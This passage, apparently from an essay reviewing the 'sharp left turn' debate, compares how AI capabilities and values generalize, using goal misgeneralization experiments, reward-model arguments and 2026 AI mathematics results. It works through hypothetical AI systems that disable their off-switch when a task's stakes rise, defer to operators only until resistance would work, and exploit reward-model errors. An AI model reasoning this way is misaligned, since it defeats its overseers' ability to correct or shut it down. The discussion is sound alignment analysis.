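The same post argues that almost any training makes a system more capable, even training that goes wrong. If engineers accidentally trained a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records, it would still know more than before. Even learning to deceive a supervisor can make a system cleverer. Training a system to have particular values leaves much less room for mistakes, because only accurate feedback about those values moves it toward them.

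Developers can give corrective feedback on values too. When a rater catches a chatbot lying, SGD makes similar lies less likely, just as it would correct a wrong date, and within training the two corrections can be equally strong. But raters correct only the cases that someone thought to include and that they judged properly, whereas a flaw in a bridge's design can still show up in how the bridge performs after the rating ends. Yudkowsky also notes that human raters make systematic mistakes, so a system that learns their judgments perfectly learns the mistakes as well.

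This is a good argument that corrections to a system's goals must come from people, but the world may not correct its beliefs as widely as Yudkowsky supposes. A network with fixed weights learns nothing lasting from a failed bridge unless it keeps notes or someone retrains it. A false belief can also last indefinitely if it never affects the network's plans. The asymmetry between beliefs and goals is therefore greatest for systems that act in the world, notice their failures and keep what they learn.

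### A method and what it serves

Soares describes good thinking as an attractor, a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points. Training on code, physics problems and negotiation rewards some of the same habits, such as checking a belief against the evidence and dropping a plan that isn't working. Soares compares this to arithmetic. The simple laws that apply when people add up their apples and divide the total also apply to every other sum, so a system that has learned those laws can do sums it has never seen.

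He then says that the attractor has a free parameter, meaning a quantity that the rest of the description leaves open. Here it is what the system is trying to achieve. The standard formula for rational choice shows where it sits. For each available action a, add up over the possible outcomes o:

value of a = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

and choose the action with the highest value. P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the system takes the action, and U(o) is how much the system wants that outcome. Evidence can show that P is wrong, but no amount of evidence about the world determines U. A route planner works much the same way. It needs an accurate map, and the map doesn't tell it where the driver wants to go.

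Yudkowsky adds that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which is why a single kind of mind can do so many different tasks, but that alignment has no such core for training to find. If he's right, training that favors simple solutions will tend to find general competence before good values.

But a free parameter can still be set well. Drivers using satnav mostly get where they want to go, because they type in the destination. Soares's picture implies only that becoming competent won't by itself give a system the right goal. To conclude that the goal will be wrong, he also needs the premise that developers are bad at setting it.

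The picture also depends on a capable network keeping its methods and its goals in separable parts, as the formula does, and it may not. A model that learned to comfort people by imitating those who do it well might have no separate parts for the skill and the motive. Soares expects training to pull systems toward the general form, but he also says that a system needn't fall far into the attractor to do impressive things, since humans are far from perfectly rational and still outdo chimpanzees at many things. An AI could similarly become dangerous, or useful, long before its goals and methods were cleanly separated.

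### How OpenMind loses its restraints

In Soares's fictional example, the developer OpenMind trains its systems to accept removal from games by certain characters. A system that passes this training might have learned to defer to its operators, or it might have learned that resisting those characters in those games isn't rewarded. Its scores would be the same either way. It also learns to plan from the same games.

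Then one system becomes able to plan well outside the games. It can now work out that its operators could switch it off, and that it would then achieve nothing. "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead," as Yudkowsky puts it, and the same is true of almost any other task. Writers on AI safety call staying on an instrumental goal, meaning one worth pursuing because it helps achieve other goals. The system's training against wishful thinking survives because wishful thinking would spoil its plans, but its training to accept shutdown gets in the way of those plans.

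Yudkowsky compares such a restraint to training a system on arithmetic until it has learned the general rules, then teaching it that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. The system might answer 555 whenever it is asked that exact question. But it could also double 222, or add 111 four times, and everything else it has learned about numbers would lead it back to 444.

Some invented figures show how a restraint could pass every test and still fail. Suppose that finishing a task is worth 100 points to an AI, and that there is a 10 percent chance its operators will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects 90 points. If it disables the switch, its chance of finishing rises to 99 percent, but training has given it a distaste for resisting that is worth 20 points:

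leave the switch alone: 0.90 × 100 = 90

disable the switch: 0.99 × 100 − 20 = 79

The restraint holds. Now give the same AI a task worth 1,000 points:

leave the switch alone: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900

disable the switch: 0.99 × 1,000 − 20 = 970

Its distaste for resisting is the same as before, but it now disables the switch. Tests with small stakes would not have revealed this.

The example works only if the AI treats the restraint as a limited penalty to weigh against a separate goal. If the AI ruled out interfering with the switch entirely, or if its goal were to defer to its operators, raising the stakes would change nothing. Soares assumes the restraints are limited penalties when he describes them as patches. Yudkowsky offers some support for this assumption in *AGI Ruin*, where he reports that he and his colleagues looked for a consistent mathematical description of an agent that accepts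 being switched off but doesn't try to bring this about, and never found one. That suggests the problem is hard for an idealized agent, but it is only weak evidence about what a neural network might learn from examples.

Soares uses a task from Yudkowsky to show what a solution would have to achieve. An AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the cellular level, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry this closely takes extraordinary ability. If the AI does so rather than something else it could do, that shows its developers can direct it, and if it then stops, that shows their restraints have held.

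### Two goals with the same score

OpenMind's difficulty in reading the rehearsals has an exact form. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and earns a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Let T be the set of situations that training covers, and let R(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in situation s. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. Policy A pursues the goal that the developers intend, and policy B pursues some other goal. Suppose that:

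R(s, A(s)) = R(s, B(s)) for every situation s in T

Suppose also that in at least one situation outside T, the developers would be glad about what A does and appalled by what B does.

If situation s comes up n(s) times in training, the total reward for a policy is the sum of n(s) × R(s, policy(s)) over all the situations in T. Every term for A equals the matching term for B, so the totals are equal whatever n(s) is. Showing the system each case ten times as often multiplies both totals by ten, so they stay equal.

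Bayes' rule gives the same result for a learner that weighs the two goals as hypotheses about what earns reward:

P(A | rewards) ÷ P(B | rewards) = [P(A) ÷ P(B)] × [P(rewards | A) ÷ P(rewards | B)]

The two goals predict the same rewards in training, so the last ratio is 1. A learner that starts out favoring B by four to one will still favor it by four to one after 100,000 cases. SGD doesn't do this calculation, but the rewards give it no way to distinguish the two goals either. Which goal the network learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to learn some patterns more readily than others.

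Further training on the same cases could still alter the system. For example, developers often add a small penalty for large weights, which could shift a network from one goal to another that is simpler to represent. The simpler goal may or may not be the one the developers intended.

One new case can break the tie if A and B earn different rewards in it, but developers have to be able to produce such a case. They could easily separate "accept removal" from "accept removal by characters with red hats" by changing the hats. It is much harder to separate "defer to the operators" from "defer to the operators until resisting would work", because those goals differ only where resistance would work or the system thinks it would. Yudkowsky argues that a system first gets a real chance to overpower its creators when it is already dangerous, and he expects lessons from toy versions to fail.

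*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes staging more of these situations anyway. The training would vary both the decisions and their contexts, and would include choices such as whether to evade human control and how to run the world if given the chance. The paper warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. A more basic problem is that if the system recognizes that a situation is staged, both goals still lead to good behavior.

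A tie in reward between the intended goal and its rivals may be the better case for developers. The Goodfire post argues that the intended goal will often earn less than some rival. An AI with something like human empathy might pause partway through ten million calculus problems to consider whether they were the best use of its time, and it would lose out to an AI that never paused. Raters who prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones would similarly penalize honesty. In such cases, more training favors the wrong goal. The post doesn't measure how often this happens, and developers who notice a bad incentive can remove it, but the post's examples don't require unusual conditions.

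### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstration of such a tie in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks. The experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned points. During training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps and became good at reaching the coin.

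The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level.

The agent may have been heading for the end wall, which had also been there every time. To test this, the team built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. The training method used two components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So a single training run with a correct reward produced two different wrong targets, moving right for the actor and the wall for the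 critic.

Training constantly corrected the agent's poor jumping, because falling into lava meant missing the coin in any level. It did not correct the agent for mistaking the end of the level for the goal, because that mistake did not reduce its reward during training. This is a small-scale example of Yudkowsky's asymmetry, and it does not depend on evolution.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly improved how often agents went for it, even though the penalty for ignoring the coin and going right must have been small. If an agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it about half the time, it loses an average of 5 out of 10 points on those levels. Across all levels, that averages 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points per level, or 1 percent of the full reward.

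*Goal Misgeneralization* (Rohin Shah, Vikrant Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of each level in training, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. This result is even more encouraging because the trained goal generalized well beyond its training cases.

Training cases that distinguish between the two goals don't always work so well. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept going to the corner after they moved the cheese. They then let the cheese vary within a region around the corner during training. Heading for the corner was now a good but imperfect strategy, and agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

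A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, which required keys. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It had learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves. The researchers suggest that such substitute goals are often easier to learn because they involve simpler features or are achieved more often.

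To distinguish a wrong goal from a lost skill, they tested whether an agent's behavior was better explained by pursuit of a goal or by fixed responses to what it sees. If the agent earns little reward but the goal explanation fits better, it has misgeneralized its goal. They tried this on scripted paths across a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that a path leading efficiently to the target's former location was goal-directed, compared with 0.0674 for a path that wandered until it reached a memorized route. The calculation soon becomes impractical for larger systems, but it shows that the distinction doesn't depend only on how an observer describes a failure.

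CoinRun shows that a goal can fail while skills survive, but it provides weaker support for the claim that competence generalizes *further* than values. The researchers moved the coin and left the enemies, the lava and the physics as they were, so the change tested the goal much harder than the skills. Had they instead left the coin in place and introduced unfamiliar enemies, the skills might have failed while the agent kept heading for the coin. The experiment therefore doesn't show which usually fails first when a system's environment changes in many ways at once.

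In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference might come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. It also describes a method that kept learning in the new levels without any reward information there, and did go back for the coin. The derivation doesn't rule this out. Training rewards couldn't separate the two goals, but a learning method can still respond in its own way when features that used to occur together no longer do.

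### The case for values generalizing further

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, thinks trained values will likely generalize further than competence, the opposite of what pessimists expect. Developers can't ask people to rate every answer a language model gives, so they usually train a reward model to predict the ratings, then train the language model to give answers with high predicted ratings. Millidge read a passing remark in a paper on this method that the reward model usually generalizes better than the model producing the answers. He came to believe that this holds generally, because judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about.

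He first argues that reward models take little effort to build. A reward model is often a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large language model that has already learned to represent the world, which is the hard part. Language models also seem to judge ethical situations about as well as people do. His theoretical argument comes from computer science, where checking a proof is typically much easier than finding one.

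He also thinks uncertainty is less of a problem for values. An AI that isn't sure whether something is good can treat it as bad and avoid it, while one that isn't sure how to do something has to explore and get the details right. His remaining arguments concern people, who seldom fail because they mistake a bad situation for a good one. More often they don't know what they want or can't get it. Small children know when things aren't going their way long before they can do much about it.

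Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, sums up this side with an example. He has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he firmly opposes anyone making one. If people can pass on preferences to an AI at all, they can pass on preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do. The AI's values could then cover an action well before the AI could perform it.

There is some experimental support for this. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that an evaluator trained on people's judgments of easier mathematics problems could usefully score solutions to harder ones. But solutions in mathematics are right or wrong, and much of the dispute is about whether judgments of good and bad outcomes generalize in a similar way.

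The comparison with proofs has the same limitation. A proof checker has an exact definition of a mistake. Someone judging an AI's plan for a new drug or tax system can't see its consequences from the text alone, and may have to understand the field nearly as well as the AI does. The examples about people have a different weakness. Children develop strong preferences early, but not necessarily the ones their parents wanted. Developers need an AI to have the developers' own goals, and the examples don't show that this is easy.

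Millidge himself adds that a reward model may judge well on average and still have errors that a powerful system can find by searching for whatever the reward model scores highest. Suppose a reward model wrongly approves one plan in a million. An AI that considers a billion plans will find about a thousand such plans. If some of them score higher than every plan the reward model approves correctly, the AI will choose one of them. Millidge notes that in current systems the reward model is typically much less powerful than the system it judges. Developers can limit how hard the AI searches, but then it can achieve less.

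### What pretraining collects besides skills

Millidge also thinks that AI systems learn values largely as a by-product of pretraining. People often write about what is good, fair or cruel, so a model that learns to predict their writing has plenty of material for learning what they value. If pretraining provides a one-time gain from what humanity has learned about chemistry and engineering, that gain also includes what humanity has written about how to behave. One commenter on Byrnes's essay listed some of this writing, including millions of personal stories with other people's reactions, judges' reasoning, and thousands of philosophy books. Such writing specifies values in more detail than a few innate drives for food and comfort do.

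This is a serious challenge to the claim that nothing pulls an AI's goals toward human ones. Soares replies that knowing what people want is different from being moved by it. A good confidence trickster, for example, understands his victims' hopes in detail. In the formula for rational choice, pretraining puts human values into P, the system's picture of the world, as facts about how people think and what they will do, but it needn't put them into U, the system's utility function. Pretraining text also records many different values, including those of bullies and fanatics, and a model has to learn to predict all of them.

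Millidge finds it increasingly unlikely that AI systems will fail to *understand* human values as they become more capable. Soares could accept this main conclusion without changing his mind about the sharp left turn. But Millidge also describes how understanding might guide action. In a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions, developers could have a model of human values score the predicted results, and the system would act on the scores. He calls this step trivial. He is much less sure how to instill values in the parts of a system that act from trained habit, and says he doesn't completely understand it.

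Pretraining might help here as well. The agent in CoinRun had seen only pixels, and "go right" was easier to learn than "get the coin". A language model already has a rich concept of what people want when its later training begins. That training may only need to connect the model's behavior to the concept, which should take far fewer examples than building the concept from nothing. In the Bayes' rule calculation, this changes the starting odds. If the learner began by favoring the intended goal four to one, it would still favor that goal after training that failed to distinguish the two.

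Pretraining also teaches a model concepts close to the intended goal. A model that learns what people want will also learn what raters approve of, and what people say they want when someone is watching. Where raters make mistakes, predicting their approval fits the training data better than doing what would benefit them. Nobody has a general way to calculate which of these concepts training will make the model's goal, so both sides are guessing about the odds. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* therefore describes the task as getting models to behave well for the right reasons, so that they can be relied on where nobody can check.

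Another commenter on Byrnes's essay offered a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on those odds. Concepts exist to cover new cases, so behavior that follows from a concept should generalize better than behavior tied to a simple signal. An animal's innate rewards have to rely on signals like sweetness, because DNA has little room to describe anything more abstract. But food can be sweet without being nourishing. A person who cares about being healthy can turn down a sweet that didn't exist when they formed that goal. The commenter suggested giving AI systems their goals in ordinary language, or in some other way that uses the concepts they have already learned.

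CoinRun shows why written instructions could help. The coin is always on the right-hand side in ordinary levels, so no number of them could show which of the two is the goal, but the instruction "get the coin, wherever it is" would. Language can rule out a mistaken goal without a training case that exposes it. However, the instruction works only if the system is trying to do what instructions mean, which training also has to teach. A system that follows instructions as people intend them could earn the same reward, in every case developers can check, as one that does so only where someone might notice the difference.

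The commenter was not confident that things would go well by default, and expected any goals given in language to mix or compete with goals that training instilled in other ways. Even a well-chosen concept has to keep its meaning as the system learns. "Human flourishing" may be clear enough in situations people have written about, but much less clear in situations that an AI's own discoveries create.

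## Open-ended learning and what pretraining leaves out

Pretraining gives a model what people have already written. An AI system that can keep making discoveries by itself will eventually face new situations, with choices that neither its training nor the human record covers. Steven Byrnes rebuilt the case for the sharp left turn around this possibility in January 2025. He had argued since 2021 that evolution is a poor model of how people will create advanced AI, and he agrees with Pope that few detailed lessons carry over from evolution to AI development. But he thinks Pope's explanation of human progress leaves out much of what drove it.

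### Three ingredients of progress

Suppose someone locks a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with nothing but pens and paper. They will come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in, although nobody has given them any new information. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes calls this autonomous learning and breaks it down into three ingredients:

1. Generation and transmission: people come up with ideas and pass them on.
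2. Selection: the better ideas survive, often because people can tell that they are true or useful.
3. Open-ended accumulation: people build new ideas on top of the survivors, and the process repeats with no fixed end.

Natural selection works in a similar way. Mutation produces variants, the better ones spread, and later mutations arise in genomes that already contain the earlier improvements.

Pope's rebuttal focuses on transmission, where language models are closer to people than to other animals. Byrnes accepts the comparison but argues that transmission isn't enough. He says an AI that could only absorb and produce ideas would still be very useful, because the people working with it could discard the bad ideas and build on the good ones. Without those people, nonsense would accumulate, and he gives the example of misleading AI-generated pictures filling image searches.

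He argues that AI systems with all three ingredients could move arbitrarily far beyond present human knowledge, much as people today have moved beyond what the ancient Egyptians knew. He thinks general intelligence is more about working out how to do things one has never done before than about already having many skills.

This is a fair criticism of Pope's 2023 essay. Its calculation for culture measures how much learning survives from one generation to the next and counts all of it as progress. A village that passed down every rumor would therefore score as well as one that passed down only what worked.

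Byrnes grants that pretrained models have some judgment. He says chatbots can give decent opinions on whether an idea is plausible, and models trained to reason sometimes notice halfway through a problem that an explanation doesn't fit. His complaint about the models of early 2025 was that these judgments didn't change them permanently. A person who realizes that a belief is wrong gives it up, and a healthy scientific field removes discredited ideas from its textbooks, so the next students start with better ideas. A language model could build on its own corrections only within its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take into account at once. To make the corrections last, its developers had to train it again.

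### Outside evidence and internal judgment

A learner can test an idea against new evidence, by running an experiment or watching a plan fail. It can also judge the idea by thinking about whether it is plausible and fits with what the learner already knows. Natural selection relies entirely on outside evidence, since it involves no understanding of the variants that live or die. Mathematicians working without computers rely almost entirely on internal judgment, and most research mixes the two.

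Pope had named AIs that gather their own training data as one of the few routes to very fast progress. Such a system might collect and analyze biological data much faster than human scientists do. Byrnes takes this to imply that counting an AI's new datasets and training runs would show how far it had got beyond human knowledge, an idea he calls "complete nonsense". He compares evidence to fuel, and judgment to the engine and steering wheel, because someone has to work out which experiment would be informative and what its result means. Some scientists have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. In his own neuroscience research, he often finds that the data he needs is already in published papers, but nobody has analyzed it well.

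If that is common, a model pretrained on every paper would learn the findings that people stated, but it would still have to work out for itself the findings in those papers that nobody noticed.

Byrnes imagines a cynic who points out that the fields with little outside evidence, such as moral philosophy, economics and military strategy, are in the worst state, and who asks why human judgment has achieved so little there if it is so powerful. Byrnes finds some truth in this objection but thinks it's too strong. He adds that his main argument holds whether an AI relies on evidence, judgment or a mixture.

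But the mixture does affect how quickly an AI could progress. An AI that had to wait for evidence might still progress quickly in programming, where a test can take seconds. But if a drug's side effects take five years to appear, no trial could detect them sooner, however well designed.

### The story of Ev

Byrnes wants a better comparison than evolution. He compares the human genome to the code a developer writes to train a system, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training itself. A developer is then like someone who designs a learning brain and decides what it will find rewarding. Byrnes imagines such a designer and calls her Ev.

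Ev is a clever but not all-knowing demigod working 100,000 years ago, when people had roughly today's anatomy and intelligence. She wants her humans to be good at passing on their genes, so she gives them brains that can learn about the world and innate drives to guide the learning. Injury hurts, so they avoid it, and sugar tastes good, especially when they are hungry. She tests the design in the Africa of that time, adjusts it until her humans do well, and then leaves them alone until 2025.

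When Ev comes back, the innate drives still work, and people like sweet food and sex and dislike pain. But they have invented ice cream and Coca-Cola, and they satisfy a curiosity meant for the surrounding landscape by exploring imaginary ones on a screen. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter. Others object to parts of Ev's design and use drugs to reduce hunger, improve attention or prevent pregnancy. Byrnes notes that many of these inventions satisfy an innate drive more directly than anything in Ev's Africa could.

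Byrnes claims only that Ev would be surprised, and that people who build AI may be surprised in the same way. He dismisses the question of whether she would be pleased, because she is fictional and many different goals could have led her to build the same ancient humans. For example, if people one day replaced their DNA with a tougher synthetic molecule, a designer who wanted genes copied in any form might not mind, but one who cared about DNA in particular would be horrified.

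### Shifts that the learner causes

In Byrnes's story, Ev has also designed wasps and trees, and they sometimes surprise her too. Usually something outside the species changes, such as the climate or the competition, and behavior that used to work stops working. Occasionally a species changes its own surroundings, as when a burrowing animal slowly alters the soil. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift, meaning that the learner's own activity creates situations its designer never tested. Humans have caused by far the fastest and strangest such shift Ev has seen.

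In the CoinRun experiments, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin and then moved the coin. An agent that caused such a shift itself would be more like a player who learned to redesign the level. The researchers could include other coin positions in training, which helped, but nobody could have tested Ev's humans on video games in the Pleistocene. Developers likewise can't test an AI on technology it has yet to invent. Byrnes thinks that a system's skills would survive such a shift because the three ingredients work in any orderly world, but that its trained values have no comparable support.

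The comparison has a weakness. Ev's humans were thousands of generations of separate learners who shared a design, and each grew up in the world the previous generation had left. An AI that keeps learning for years would be a single learner, and it might retain its early values in a way that a succession of children would not. Byrnes compares the AI to a person whose goals change over decades. That seems a closer match, but we know much less about how far a person's goals would move in a life that included thousands of years of discoveries.

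The story does answer one part of the cultural-overhang rebuttal, Pope's description of the human jump as the release of an overhang. Ev's humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains, and nobody outside the species gave them better ones or new lessons. Byrnes is confident that if Ev went away for another 100,000 years, she would be even more shocked on her return. Humans are still generating ideas, selecting them and building on them, which keeps changing their surroundings.

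Pope and Byrnes are partly talking about different quantities. Pope's arithmetic compares how fast culture and genes accumulate useful changes, so it gives a speed. The switch from genes to culture could happen only once, but people have kept accumulating changes at the faster rate ever since. A language model trained on human writing starts roughly where people have got to. How quickly it goes further depends on who selects and accumulates the new changes. If people do, their pace limits it, but if the AI does, people may no longer be able to keep up.

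Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" for the transition from AI that lacks open-ended learning to AI that has it. He treats this as separate from training bigger models and from having AIs do AI research, because humans improved so much without redesigning their brains. He can imagine the transition happening in a single training run, with a better method, in which the AI keeps improving. But he would bet on a more gradual transition, perhaps lasting a couple of years, and he cynically expects people to waste that time.

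One objection is that Ev stayed away for 100,000 years, while developers can watch their systems as they run. Byrnes considers this important. He doubts that tests before release can give much confidence about an AI that will keep having new ideas, but he thinks supervising it while it works would make a considerable difference, if people could still follow what it was doing.

### Pope's loop

Pope has his own account of how an AI could improve without new data, which Byrnes quotes. The AI has to be better at recognizing good work than at producing it. It can then produce a lot, score the results and train on the best. Written out as an algorithm, with M for the model, D for its training data and C for the classifier that does the scoring, this becomes:

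1. Train M on D.
2. Sample a large number of outputs from M.
3. Score each output with C, which may be M itself in the role of judge.
4. Keep the outputs with the highest scores as a new dataset, D′.
5. Train M on D′ and return to step 2.

All three of Byrnes's ingredients appear here: the model generates, the classifier selects, and retraining makes the gain permanent. So although Pope's essay leaves selection out of its account of culture, he has thought about it elsewhere.

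Some invented numbers show where the loop stalls. Say that M answers 1,000 hard questions and gets 100 right. Of its 900 wrong answers, C can recognize 850, but the other 50 look just as good to it as the right ones. C therefore keeps 150 answers, of which 100 are right. If the retrained model reproduces those proportions, its accuracy rises from 10 percent to 67 percent:

100 ÷ (100 + 50) ≈ 0.67

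That is a large improvement from a single round, but the loop has now removed every error that C can detect. The next D′ is therefore also 67 percent right, and so is the one after that. Further rounds could even do harm. If C scores a confident wrong answer slightly higher than a hesitant right one, each round will make confident wrong answers more common.

Chess avoids this problem because the rules determine who has won. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned by playing against itself, and a simulator that could recognize checkmate was able to judge any number of games correctly. Proof assistants such as Lean do the same for mathematics. These programs check each step of a proof written in a formal language, so a wrong proof can't pass by looking convincing. If C were this kind of checker in the example, it would reject all 900 wrong answers, and D′ would contain only right ones.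 C would also stay just as reliable when M moved on to harder problems.

Training on verifiable rewards applies this idea to language models through reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that must pass tests. Even a perfect checker has limits. If M never finds a correct proof, there is nothing to reinforce. And Lean can check that a proof establishes a theorem, but not whether the theorem was worth proving.

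Byrnes replies that Pope underrates human judgment in his loop, because C can improve too. People who spend years on mathematics get better at sensing which ideas are plausible and important, and they did so for centuries without proof assistants. He mentions Alexander Grothendieck, who felt slow and clumsy beside his colleagues but used his renowned sense of which concepts belonged together to rebuild large parts of modern mathematics.

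In the numerical example, suppose that C learns to recognize half of the errors it used to miss. From the next 1,000 answers it would keep the 667 right ones and about 167 wrong ones, and accuracy would rise to 80 percent:

667 ÷ (667 + 167) ≈ 0.80

One way C could learn this without being told which answers are wrong is to look for contradictions. If two answers that C accepted can't both be true, at least one is false, and finding out which may reveal a mistake that C has been overlooking elsewhere. This method would miss errors that are all consistent with one another, so it doesn't guarantee better judgment. But it shows that the loop needn't stop at the limit of C's initial abilities.

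Another question is whether judgment learned on checkable problems carries over to uncheckable ones. In early 2025, Byrnes saw signs that it did within science and mathematics, but he had also heard that the new reasoning models had become slightly worse at poetry.

### Mathematics in 2026

When Byrnes wrote his essay, he could still say that no AI had autonomously proved a long-standing conjecture, though he joked that he hadn't checked the news for several hours. AI systems proved a great many such conjectures in 2026.

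One result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves up to three variables. Trying every possibility takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better methods slow this growth, but according to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed number c greater than zero. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted this with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The method can also count the solutions.

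An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without any human input, in 14 million tokens of output, or roughly ten million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The result has a formal proof in Lean. An internal OpenAI model reached a similar result independently.

The model clearly supplied the generation here. It must also have supplied much of the selection, because Lean can check a claim only after someone has stated it precisely, and a search that long involves many choices between half-formed ideas. The model also built on its own intermediate steps, although people had chosen the type of problem where success is easiest to confirm. The website that hosts the paper lists human understanding of it as "some parts", a small example of the difficulty that Byrnes foresaw for supervisors.

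OpenAI had released a much larger batch on October 6, with results on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took roughly three hours of ordinary computing. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from one agent working from a single prompt. So people chose the problems but did not steer each attempt.

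About 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. The rest are more informative about judgment, since no program had certified the whole argument. Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that needed repairs in the first few days, together fewer than one in twenty of the results. They also point out that only 21 percent were counterexamples. This matters because a search can sometimes find a counterexample by trying enough cases, whereas a general proof usually requires a chain of ideas.

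The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, followed on November 20. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) credits this proof to a person, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models.

An earlier episode suggests that models could still misjudge their own work. In an account it revised in August 2026, Anthropic described a mathematical result that Claude doubted at first and reached after some encouraging prompts. Anthropic suggested that Claude may have learned from its training that open problems are hard and AI models are limited. If so, pretraining had given Claude an outdated picture of AI, and a person had to correct for this by telling it to go on.

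The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favorite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he says he was stunned to find it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The literature already contained the trick, but not these uses of it. This supports Byrnes's point about unread implications and also suggests that part of the progress came from recombining what people had already found. Human mathematicians work that way too, and Sauer himself had used the trick several times in unexpected places.

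All of this is still mathematics, where experts can eventually settle even an argument that no program has checked. It doesn't show how well an AI would select ideas in law or economics, where experts may disagree indefinitely.

### Where the gains are kept

These accounts are consistent with a model that didn't change while it worked. Anthropic's description of the 3-SAT discovery mentions output but no new training. By the standard Byrnes set in 2025, a discovery that stays in the context window hardly counts as accumulation.

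But these discoveries outlasted the context window because someone published them. OpenAI's batch includes a 62-page paper on whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that its proof depends on two other new results from the batch. Four other papers rely on a result about the Riemann zeta function that the model also produced. Mathematics is unusually well suited to building on earlier results because, as djbinder remarks, a proven theorem stays proven. A later model can use it without repeating the work.

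Human culture accumulated in much the same way, through records outside any one brain. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2022 that an AI might improve faster by writing documents to itself than through training. Papers that later runs of a model can read are a slow version of this.

A library doesn't preserve everything people learn. A mathematician who spends a year on a theorem also becomes a better mathematician, and most of that improvement never appears in the paper. For a model to improve in this way, its weights would have to change as it worked. Researchers call this continual learning. It has long been difficult because a network trained only on new material tends to lose some of what it learned before. Developers can avoid this problem by adding a model's best work to the next model's training data, but then they, or a procedure they set up, decide what is worth keeping.

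AI companies do keep another kind of gain, since an agent's improvements to training code or methods benefit the next model. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated how much of this work its agents could do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. In October, agents completed without human intervention 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

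Humans did most of the selection. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) stated that people still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. Part of this judgment could move to machines fairly easily, because a proposed improvement in training can be tested by training a small model with it and measuring the result. This is slower and more expensive than checking a proof in Lean, and a method that helps a small model may fail in a large one. But AI research is much closer to mathematics than to moral philosophy in how easily its ideas can be tested.

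### What the loss curves add

In November 2026, OpenAI published measurements of how well 13 of its models predict text after pretraining. It tested them on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss.

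Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, which is 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself went from falling by about 2 percent a year to falling by about 14 percent:

1 − e^(−0.022) ≈ 0.02

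1 − e^(−0.156) ≈ 0.14

These gains are in the weights, so they certainly persist, but it is much less clear that AI produced them. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, once it solved the problem, could apply two years of human research and a stock of unused computing power at once. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but considers it the default explanation unless someone offers a better one. If so, the acceleration was itself the release of an overhang that had nothing to do with culture, and a lab could build up another whenever a technical problem holds back part of its work.

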